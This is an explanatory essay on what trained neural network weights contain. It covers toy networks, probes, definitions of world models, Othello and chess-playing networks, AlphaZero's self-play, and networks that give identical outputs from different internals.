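# What Neural Networks Store in Their Weights, and What Good Play in Games Shows About It

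## What it would mean for weights to hold knowledge

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Neural networks can write text, sort images and play board games, but researchers disagree about what the trained weights contain. Some think the weights hold knowledge of a subject, such as the rules of a game, in a form that an investigator could find and read. Others think they only produce good outputs, using regularities in the examples that may have little to do with the subject.

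Good outputs alone do not show that a network's weights hold knowledge of its subject. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Melanie Mitchell, 2025) describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like those in its training set, but its developers noticed that it tended to label a lesion malignant when the picture included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in their pictures of malignant lesions. The weights held an association between rulers and malignancy that helped on the test but would be useless in a clinic.

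### Weights, activations and training

A network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and passes on the result, usually after a small adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights stay the same once training ends.

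A network small enough to write out makes the difference plain. It takes two positive numbers, a and b, and has three neurons between input and output:

- h₁ = max(0, a − b)
- h₂ = max(0, b − a)
- h₃ = max(0, a + b)
- output = 1 × h₁ + 1 × h₂ + 0 × h₃

The weights are the multipliers: 1 and −1 for h₁, −1 and 1 for h₂, 1 and 1 for h₃, then 1, 1 and 0 for the output. For a = 5 and b = 3 the activations are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 2. For a = 3 and b = 5 the activations are 0, 2 and 8, and the output is again 2. The network computes the distance between two numbers, although none of its nine weights is a distance.

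Training finds such weights by gradient descent. Suppose the weight from h₁ to the output starts at 0.5 instead of 1, and the others are already right. On the input (5, 3) the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the correct answer is 2. A common measure of error is the squared difference, here (1 − 2)² = 1. By calculus, the error changes with the weight at a rate of 2 × (1 − 2) × 2 = −4. Because this rate is negative, a larger weight would lower the error, so the procedure raises the weight a little. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, the output rises to 1.8, and the error falls to 0.04. Real training computes such a rate for every weight at once and repeats the step over many examples. The procedure doesn't specify how the network should arrive at its answers.

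In larger networks the layers build on one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, gives the example of an image model whose first layers may detect edges and whose deeper layers combine edges into faces or objects. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have the same ingredients. Their input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their output is a probability for every token that might come next. The penalty during training is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. This penalty is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.69 for 0.5. The same procedure trains a network to continue a game record when the tokens are moves instead of words.

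### Four separate claims

People who say that a network "knows" something may mean any of four things.

1. A researcher can decode the information from the activations.
2. The network uses the information to produce its output.
3. The network holds the information in one form that serves every case.
4. A researcher can locate the information in particular weights.

The usual evidence for decoding comes from a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from the activations. In the distance network, (h₁ + h₂ + h₃) ÷ 2 always equals the larger of the two inputs. For (5, 3), it is (2 + 0 + 8) ÷ 2 = 5. A probe would find this formula easily, even though nobody trained the network to report the larger number. How much this success shows depends partly on one's theory of representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that on theories that equate representing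 a thing with carrying information about it, there is no special obstacle to language models representing the world. Others require more than carrying information. When Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark decoded the locations of cities from a language model, the psychologist Gary Marcus objected in *Muddles about models* that the decoded map put dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean, and that a correlation with location is no substitute for a map.

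To show that a network uses information, a researcher has to change an activation and watch the output. Raising h₃ from 8 to 18 moves the probe's reading of the larger number from 5 to 10, but the output stays at 2 because the weight from h₃ to the output is zero. The network holds the information but does not use it. The philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) makes the same distinction in *Representation in large language models* with a paper map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, but someone who can only mop up spilled milk with it is not using that information. Yetman counts an internal state as a representation if it carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind the behaviour.

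Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount how researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and for pictures of it. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge. So the pattern affects the output. But ten times the maximum is far outside ordinary operation, and Yiling Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, cautions that such amplification does not by itself show that the model makes every inference about the bridge that one might credit to it.

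The same case bears on whether a network holds information in a single form, since one pattern served for different languages and for images. The distance network does not use a single form. One neuron handles the pairs in which a is larger and another handles the rest, and testing the outputs would not reveal the split. A researcher could support the claim of a single form by showing that a pattern or mechanism found in one set of situations has the same function in others, so that changing it for one situation changes it for all of them. Critics who describe "fractured" representations doubt that ordinary training produces a single form.

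Where knowledge is located in the weights is a separate question, because every activation depends on the input as well as the weights. Setting the weight from h₂ to the output to zero makes the distance network fail whenever b is larger, but it works as before whenever a is larger. An analogous result in a large network would be a small set of weights that can be altered to change one piece of knowledge wherever it matters without affecting the rest. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) contrasts methods that describe a network through its activations with methods that describe it through the parameters (weights) it uses on each input. Only the parameter-based methods address location directly.

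Only some of these claims are true of the distance network, so evidence for one cannot replace evidence for the others. The experiments on real networks also address the claims separately.

### Definitions of a world model

Much of the dispute involves the term "world model". Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism might carry a small-scale model of external reality in its head and try out actions on it. People now use the term in quite different ways. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) complain of heated conversations in which it is unclear what people are arguing about, and they offer a definition that can be tested by experiment.

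Let W be the world that generates the data, X the network's inputs, Z its activations at some middle layer and Y its outputs. An observation function α turns a state of the world into an input. The first part of the network, f₁, takes X to Z, and the second part, f₂, takes Z to Y. A world model is then a simplified picture M of the world that one can reach by two routes. One route goes straight from the world to the picture, by a function φ₁. The other goes through the network: observe the world, run the first part of the network, and read the picture off the activations with a function g. The two routes must agree:

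φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In a board game, W is the game in progress, α is the act of writing down the moves, and M is the position on the board. φ₁ and g must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes beforehand. Without that restriction the definition would be trivial, since a sufficiently complex g could compute M on its own. A common choice for g is a linear function, a weighted sum of the activations.

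Even so, trivial cases remain, and Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them. In the table, k stands for a simple function in the first two rows and for a judgement about the output in the third.

| Condition | Formal requirement | Case that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No k from X to M with k = g ∘ f₁ | The sum a + b in the distance network, which is already a linear function of the input |
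| Emergent | No k from Y to M with k ∘ f₂ = g | The distance itself, which is the output |
| Causal | For some varying aspect A of the output, k ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g, where φ₂ takes M to A | The larger of a and b, which the network never uses |
| Causally complete | f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g, where φ₂ takes M to Y | The mood of a review, which does not fix its next letter |

The larger of the two inputs is not a linear function of a and b, and it cannot be determined from the output, since (5, 3) and (9, 7) both give 2. It is therefore a learned and emergent world model in the technical sense, although it has no effect on what the network does.

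The entry about reviews comes from an example that Li and colleagues work through. In 2017 Alec Radford and two co-authors trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found one neuron whose activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when they fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron has a causal effect on the tone, but many other things determine the next character. A world model may also be local, meaning its equations hold for only some states of the world. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

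This definition concerns a network's internals, not its accuracy. A lookup table from move sequences to boards would predict tic-tac-toe perfectly, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a table has a model of the game. The definition is also fairly weak. It requires M only to represent the current state, not to work out what an action would do. A linear readout may also combine many scattered fragments, so meeting the definition doesn't show that the network holds the information in one form.

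Looser uses of "world model" often require more. For Mitchell, a world model is compressed, captures causes, and can be used to run simulations and answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and reward, the term usually means a component that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Mitchell borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that helps to compare these meanings, using models of the solar system. A lookup table stores answers to a fixed list of questions. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a gravitational simulator can answer what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Li and colleagues place their definition at the level of the map. People who define the term differently can therefore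 agree on every experimental result about a network and still disagree about whether it has a world model.

### The main positions

The most sceptical view is that networks only reproduce surface statistics. Beckmann and Queloz, who reject this view, describe it as the claim that a language model is essentially a giant word-counter, which has registered how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a" but has no grasp of pets. The best-known statement of the view is the 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots" by Emily Bender and her co-authors. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University attributes the models' success largely to approximate retrieval from memory. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that the models are useless for linguistics because they are probabilistic and analyse "externalised strings of words".

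That last argument relies on a weak inference from how a network learns to what it can contain. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) calls it the "String Statistics Strawman" and replies that neural architectures can in principle implement rich generative systems far removed from surface statistics. Training on strings therefore does not limit a network to surface statistics, though any particular network might still have learned nothing deeper.

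The opposite position is that networks build models of whatever generates their data. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2023) that to predict the next token well enough, a system must understand the reality that led to the token. Quanta Magazine places Geoffrey Hinton and Chris Olah in this camp too. The argument depends heavily on what counts as "well enough". Understanding the source of the data is one way to predict it, but the tic-tac-toe table shows that in a small world even perfect prediction is possible without such understanding. In a large world no table would fit, so the question is whether a model or a very large stock of partial rules would take less capacity.

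In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, researchers in language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Several writers stand between the camps. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell accepts that there is some evidence of world models in networks trained on narrow domains such as Othello, chess and mazes, but thinks that "bags of heuristics", large collections of local rules of thumb, may explain the same abilities. She suggests that people form abstract models partly because human memory and energy are limited, while a network with room for an enormous number of special rules is under less pressure to generalise. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* leans further towards heuristics, which it considers more likely to result from next-token training. Beckmann and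 Queloz think it is a mistake to classify a whole network as one or the other, because the same model can contain memorised fragments, shallow rules and compact general mechanisms. They think it is more useful to ask which of these the model relies on for a given task.

Researchers also disagree about how much follows from a positive finding. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, concluded from work on Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello moves, that language models build world models. Wu accepts that the network represents the board and uses that representation to make predictions, but denies that this shows anything about its ability to learn another game. To support this, Wu imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same route-finding procedure. They give the same answer to every question about that map, so no test on it could tell them apart. But when given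 reports of a new set of connections, only one can draw a new map.

### Why games, and the rules of Othello

A game with fixed rules gives researchers an exact standard for checking what a network has stored, which ordinary text can't do because nobody can write down the true state of the world behind a sentence. A short program can compute the position after any sequence of moves, list every legal continuation and generate millions of fresh examples. In the notation above, W and α are fully known. Marcus notes in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* that Alan Turing's chess program of the late 1940s was built around an explicit model, which it updated after every move. Turing designed that model himself, whereas if a network that has seen only lists of moves turns out to contain a model of the board, it acquired that model through training.

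Othello has been especially useful because it has few rules and its board changes a lot. Two players, Black and White, play on an 8 × 8 board with columns lettered A to H and rows numbered 1 to 8. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with four discs in the centre, with white on D4 and E5 and black on E4 and D5. According to the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, play proceeds as follows.

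- Black moves first.
- A player places a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of opposing discs, horizontal, vertical or diagonal, lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips every disc in that line. If the move traps several lines, the player flips all of them.
- A player who cannot flip anything misses the turn. A player who can move must move.
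- The game ends when neither side can move, and whoever has more discs showing wins.

Black's possible first moves are C4, D3, E6 and F5. Suppose Black plays C4. The white disc on D4 lies between black discs on C4 and E4, so it turns black. White may reply on C3, which traps D4 on the diagonal between C3 and E5, and the disc turns white again. The written record of these two moves is "C4, C3", which doesn't mention D4 even though the disc there changed colour twice.

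A network that receives only such records is given no direct information about the board, the discs or their colours. But the legal moves at any point depend entirely on the current position and whose turn it is.

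## The playing record: how well networks do in games with fixed rules

Anyone can measure how well a network plays without looking inside it. The usual measure is the Elo rating, which chess sites and tournament organisers compute from wins, draws and losses. Only differences between ratings matter. If one player's rating is d points above another's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

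where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 200 gives about 0.76 and a gap of 400 gives about 0.91.

Most strong programs combine a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, which scores each position the search reaches. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Human experts designed the evaluation function in Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Many newer programs use a neural network as the evaluation function. Such a program's rating reflects the network and the search together, so finding out how much of its strength comes from the weights takes separate tests.

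### How AlphaZero learns from self-play

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules but no human games. Its network takes a position as input and outputs a policy, which is a probability for each move, and a value, which is an estimate of the result from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

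AlphaZero chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes this search in detail for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. The search repeats three steps many times before each move.

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q + U until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. Q is the average value found so far after that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits to it.
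2. It runs the network once on the new position and stores both outputs.
3. It adds the new value to the averages along the path and raises each visit count by one.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After two visits to A, its bonus has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2 (leaving out a factor common to all moves), while the unvisited B still has 0.3. Unless A's average is clearly better, the search now tries B. If the positions after B turn out well, B gets most of the visits. After 1,600 repetitions, the number AlphaGo Zero used in its first training run, the visit counts for A, B and C might be 400, 1,120 and 80.

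These counts become the training target. As fractions they are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, written π. Once the game ends with result z, the error for this position is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights, where v is the network's value and p its move probabilities. If v was 0.1 and the player won, the first term is 0.81. The second is about 1.09, and would fall to 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search's fractions. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce both terms. The improved network then guides a better search, which provides better targets for the next round.

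AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, starting from random weights. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine, after four hours of training with about 5,000 specialised chips generating games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Silver and colleagues also ran 1,200 games from the twelve most popular human openings, of which AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24.

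### What the network adds and what search adds

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, so it relied on its network to pick out the moves worth examining. Such a network is far weaker without search. In their Go tournament, Silver and colleagues included a player that always chose the move AlphaGo Zero's network gave the highest probability. Its rating was 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. By the formula above, a player 2,130 points behind would score about one point in 210,000 games against the full program. But the network without search was only 89 points behind the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

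In chess, the gap between play with and without search is smaller. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports an Elo rating of 1777 for AlphaZero using its policy alone and 2470 with 400 search simulations per move.

The policy network is trained on the results of search, so even when it picks a move in one pass, it is approximating the move that many simulations would have favoured. The program around the network applies the rules by tracking the board, generating the legal moves and determining who has won. AlphaZero's network is given the position directly, unlike a network that is given only an Othello game record. AlphaZero's rating is therefore not evidence that a network can work out the position from a list of moves.

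### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without searching ahead. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict which of 128 equal ranges between 0% and 100% each estimate fell into. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move and takes the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

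The network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans in blitz, a fast form of chess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. A large stock of partial rules might explain the puzzle score, since such rules also apply to new positions, but a stored table of positions could not.

The player rated 2895 against people on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that ratings in the two groups may not be comparable, and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. The player also had trouble finishing won games, because it put many moves in the same top range and had no memory of its earlier plan. When it gave each of its five best moves a winning chance above 99%, the researchers had Stockfish confirm this and choose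 among them.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero, has since produced stronger networks. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested an older one without search and measured ratings of 2268 in a tournament and 2099 in Lichess blitz. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a newer one with 191 million parameters, trained on games in which an earlier network searched 600 positions per move. It has a rating of 2374 ± 37 with a single pass per move, and uses about one fifty-sixth as much computation per move as the 270-million-parameter network. The table shows tournament ratings from Ruoss and colleagues and from Monroe and colleagues. Monroe and colleagues tied their scale to the 270-million-parameter network's rating of 2299.

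| Player | One pass per move | One pass per legal move | 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Older Leela network | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues | – | 2299 | – |
| Leela Chessformer | 2374 | 2466 | – |

With search, Leela programs using Chessformer networks have beaten Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela policy network won all five of its games against a player rated above 2100, one of the few results against a person outside online blitz. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) consider the word "grandmaster", which appears in that title, too strong and prefer "master". They point out that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks at the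 slow time controls of serious tournaments.

In some positions, a single pass through a network does better than a large search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes one with a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the stronger side cannot break through. An earlier Chessformer gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76.3%. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still scored the position at +7, and even +3 corresponds to a winning chance above 99%. Monroe and Chalmers picked this position to illustrate their network's style, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

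### What a rating measures

A win rate or a rating measures a player's average success over the positions that arise in games against particular opponents. A different set of positions can rank the same players differently. Miłosz and colleagues showed this by training a copy of the Leela network further on puzzles alone. The copy's accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.85% to 96.80%, but its rating fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

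A network's measured strength also depends on its opponents. Another of their networks had practically the same rating as the original in a tournament with many players, but averaged 0.53 points per game against the original.

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of position. The original network solved 99.9% of puzzles with a checkmate in one move, 92.6% with a mate in three and 58.0% with a mate in five. A weakness that rarely comes up hardly affects the rating. Suppose a player loses every game that contains a certain pattern, which appears in one game in a thousand. This lowers its average score by at most 0.001 points per game, or about 0.7 Elo between equal players, while the margin of error on the Leela network's rating is 37 Elo. An opponent who can create the pattern on purpose will do much better than the rating predicts, and people have beaten very strong Go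 programs this way.

### What makes a problem bounded

A bounded problem is a task with fixed rules, a closed set of possible situations and a clear test of success. Chess and Go are bounded problems, and several parts of AlphaZero's training method depend on these properties.

Because the rules are fixed and known, a program can compute exactly what happens after any move. The search needs this to look ahead and produce the visit counts that the network learns from. Both players also see the whole board, so the network's input can contain everything relevant. Even small omissions cause problems. For example, Ruoss and colleagues gave their network the current position but not the earlier ones, so it could not detect when a repetition was about to make the game a draw, and they had to add a separate check.

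Practice games need only computing time, and a short program can determine the result of each one. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in its longer, 40-day run, and no person had to judge any of them. Winning is also the whole aim, so a player that wins more often is better at the game.

Planning a research project has none of these advantages. No program can compute what would have happened under a different plan, the planner has to find out which facts matter, and the result may take months. Experts may disagree about whether the plan was good. Developers can train a network on examples of such work, but they cannot generate millions of new attempts with exact scores.

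### Language models on game problems

General language models learn about games mostly from text, and they have been much weaker players for their size than specialised networks. Ruoss and colleagues gave their puzzles to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model from OpenAI, and it solved 66.5%. Monroe and colleagues trained a chess network with 79 million parameters that was also better at predicting human moves in online games. It predicted 57.1% of them, compared with 53.7% for a GPT-3.5 model with 175 billion parameters.

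*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made a more recent comparison using life-and-death problems from Go. In Go, players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid and capture groups by surrounding them. In a life-and-death problem, the player must identify the move that saves or kills a group, which requires checking the opponent's best replies. *TsuGO* used 200 problems at each of three difficulty levels and counted an answer as correct if its first move matched a verified solution. In one version the player chose from four moves, and in the open version it had to find the move itself.

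The study compared language models with KataGo, a Go program that combines a network with search, and with a tree search without a network. Both search programs could run at most 200 simulations per problem. The table gives the percentage correct on easy, medium and hard problems.

| Player | Four choices | Open version |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo (network and search) | 97 / 75 / 58 | 49 / 46 / 42 |
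| Gemini 3.1 Pro (language model) | 80 / 40 / 33 | 65 / 21 / 19 |
| Kimi-K2.5 (language model) | 52 / 28 / 34 | 28 / 11 / 4 |
| Search without a network | 33 / 32 / 22 | 5 / 1 / 1 |

With the same number of simulations, search found 1% of the hard solutions without a network and 42% with KataGo's network. A small amount of search finds almost none of them unless it is directed toward promising moves.

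Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the easy open problems than KataGo, but fewer than half as many of the hard ones. Trouble reading the position may explain little of KataGo's low score on the easy problems, since it solved 97% of them when given four choices. KataGo is built to win whole games, so in the open version it may have preferred a move elsewhere on the board. Bai and colleagues saw that behaviour in Logos, a language model trained on KataGo's games, but don't report whether KataGo did the same. They tested no language models from late 2026, so their results are weak evidence about the current gap between specialised and general systems.

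### The record outside games

By late 2026, neural networks had succeeded outside closed worlds like chess, where the rules never change and practice is unlimited. Sceptics had long argued that they succeed only in such worlds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a general model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. The model has also helped to solve mathematical problems that had long been open.

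In 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of open problems in mathematics. Research mathematics has no closed set of situations, and nobody could have supplied the answer to an open problem as a training example, so these results refute the claim about closed worlds. But mathematics shares an important feature with chess, which is an exact test of success. A program called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a system can make many attempts and find out with little computation which of them work. The results don't show how much success depends on having such a test.

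The evidence is more mixed for work that has no such test. The research group Epoch AI tried current models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that benchmarks tend to favour tasks that are easy to grade, whereas real work requires a model to gather context and use tools. The best models in their October trial, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% against the standards Epoch applies to its employees.

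In November Epoch ran another trial on its own work, with six models including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

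## Theory and matched networks: the same outputs from different insides

Ratings, puzzle scores and benchmark results measure a network's outputs. They can't show what its weights contain, because many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs.

### Different weights, same outputs

Two networks with different weights can give the same output for every input. For example, a network can multiply its input by 6 in two steps, using one middle neuron that passes on its total unchanged. If the weight into that neuron is 2 and the weight out of it is 3, an input of 5 gives an activation of 10 and an output of 30. If the weights are 1 and 6, the activation is 5 and the output is still 30. Any other pair with a product of 6, such as 0.5 and 12 or −2 and −3, also works. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs cannot tell which pair the network uses.

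Wider layers allow more varied changes. Let the matrix W₁ hold the weights into the middle layer and W₂ the weights out of it. For any invertible matrix A,

W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)

because A⁻¹ and A cancel. Multiplying W₁ by A mixes the middle activations in a reversible way, and multiplying W₂ by A⁻¹ undoes the mixing before it reaches the output. In the small example, A = ½ turns the weights 2 and 3 into 1 and 6. Or suppose that one neuron holds the number of black discs on an Othello board and another holds the number of white discs. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives a network whose neurons hold the total and the difference instead. A less tidy matrix would give neurons with no natural description at all.

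This identity applies to linear networks, whose neurons pass on their totals unchanged. If neurons instead replace negative totals with zero, most such mixing would change the network's outputs, but other changes to the weights leave the outputs exactly the same. One can reorder the neurons, double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, or split a neuron into two copies that each have half the outgoing weight. One can also add a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero, like h₃ in the distance network described earlier. Researchers call weights non-identifiable when the outputs do not determine them.

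### How far the insides can vary

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived formulas for every setting of the weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible error on the training data. They compared the resulting networks using a table of similarities between inputs. The similarity of two inputs is found by multiplying their activations at each middle-layer neuron and adding up the products. Rotating the activations leaves this table unchanged, so it ignores differences that come only from how information is spread over the neurons.

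Among networks with the lowest error, the similarity table can take almost any form. For example, Braun and colleagues found weights that let a network report where items belong in a hierarchy, while its activations for those items, plotted as points, traced the shape of an elephant. Conversely, two networks with identical middle activations can compute different functions, because their output weights may differ.

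They then found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights forces the similarities to reflect the task, while requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not.

The network that multiplies by 6 shows why. If noise e disturbs the input, the output is off by 6e for every choice of the two weights. Now suppose that independent noise with mean 0 and variance s² disturbs each weight instead. For an input of 1, the average squared error is

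s²(w₁² + w₂²) + s⁴

The sum w₁² + w₂² is 37 for the weights 1 and 6, and 13 for 2 and 3. Its minimum for weights whose product is 6 is 12, when both are √6 or both are −√6. So noise in the weights selects one solution, apart from its sign.

In the general case, the most robust networks minimise the sum of the squared middle activations and the squared output weights. Braun and colleagues proved that all these networks have the same similarity table, which the training data completely determine. The individual neurons can still look arbitrary, because rotating the activations gives an equally robust network.

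Networks with non-linear neurons can also differ internally while giving the same outputs. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 middle neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then altered it so that its activations for 1,024 of the images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. It still gave every training image the same label as before. They also enlarged trained networks by duplicating neurons or adding useless ones, which left every output unchanged. When noise was added to the weights, these enlarged networks generally lost accuracy faster than the originals.

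The elephants were made deliberately, however. Before the alteration, ordinary training from small starting weights had produced activations that grouped the digits by class. The mathematics describes which solutions exist, regardless of training method, so it doesn't show that training usually leads to disorderly ones. It does show that good outputs are no evidence of orderly insides. It also limits what we can learn from a probe. When Braun and colleagues let the weights drift among equally good solutions, a linear decoder fitted at the start soon failed, although the network's outputs on the task stayed the same.

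### A table and a rule that agree on every case

Two programs with the same outputs can differ in a more basic way than by a change of matrix. For example, two programs might decide whether a string of four bits contains an odd number of ones. One stores the sixteen possible strings with their answers. The other starts from 0 and flips its answer each time it reads a 1. Both answer 1 for 1011 and 0 for 1001, and they agree on the other fourteen strings. The problem is small enough to test completely, but a perfect score doesn't show which program produced it.

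The programs differ only on longer strings. For 10111 the rule gives 0, because there are four ones. The table has no entry for a string of five bits. If the program using the table looks up only the first four bits, it outputs 1, which is wrong. It gets the 16 five-bit strings that end in 0 right and the 16 that end in 1 wrong.

We could tell the two programs apart without longer strings by intervening on them. Changing one entry in the table makes the answer wrong for one string, whereas a rule that skips the third bit gets all eight strings with a 1 in that position wrong.

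A third program, between these extremes, might use two local rules. When the first two bits are equal, it answers 1 if the last two differ. When the first two bits differ, it answers 1 if the last two are equal. This program is also right on all sixteen strings. It stores far less than the table, but it has no single procedure for counting ones.

### What the size of a game rules out

A table for strings of n bits needs 2ⁿ entries, so it quickly becomes impractical as n grows. A table of board game positions has the same problem. Each of Othello's 64 squares is empty, black or white, which allows 3⁶⁴, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰, arrangements. Many of them cannot arise in play, but by common estimates about 10²⁸ are legal. For chess the usual estimate is above 10⁴⁴. The 270-million-parameter chess network described earlier can hold about 8.6 billion bits, if each weight takes 32. At one bit per position,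 it could cover about one chess position in 10³⁴.

A network that plays well across such a game therefore can't rely on a plain table, except perhaps in the opening, where the same few positions recur in many games. But it doesn't follow from the game's size that the network has a general procedure, because a collection of local rules can also cover an enormous number of positions. In Othello, one can count how many rules that would take.

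An Othello move is legal if it traps at least one line of opposing discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's color. Each choice of squares for these two end discs, with at least one square between them, gives a separate pattern. A row of eight squares contains 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs, of which 14 are adjacent, leaving 42 patterns. The eight rows and eight columns contribute 672 patterns and the diagonals 364, making 1,036 in total. A network with one neuron for each pattern could identify every legal move in every position. Nothing in it would correspond to the general idea of a line, and the neuron for a line along row 3 would be unrelated to the one for the same line along row 4.

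This patchwork needs the board as its input. A network that receives only a list of moves must first work out the colours of the discs. Local rules could also work out the colours, and researchers have found neurons in an Othello network that behave like such rules.

A patchwork makes no mistakes if it is complete, but missing patterns might be hard to notice. Only 36 of the 1,036 patterns span all eight squares of a line, with six opposing discs between the two ends. Such lines are rare in ordinary games, so a network without those 36 patterns would lose very little accuracy.

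### The Picbreeder experiment

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that have nearly identical outputs and are small enough to view in full. They doubt that better performance brings better internal representations. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training towards a fixed objective tends to split a single concept into separate mechanisms for different cases and to mix mechanisms that ought to be independent. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each concept and keeps unrelated concepts apart.

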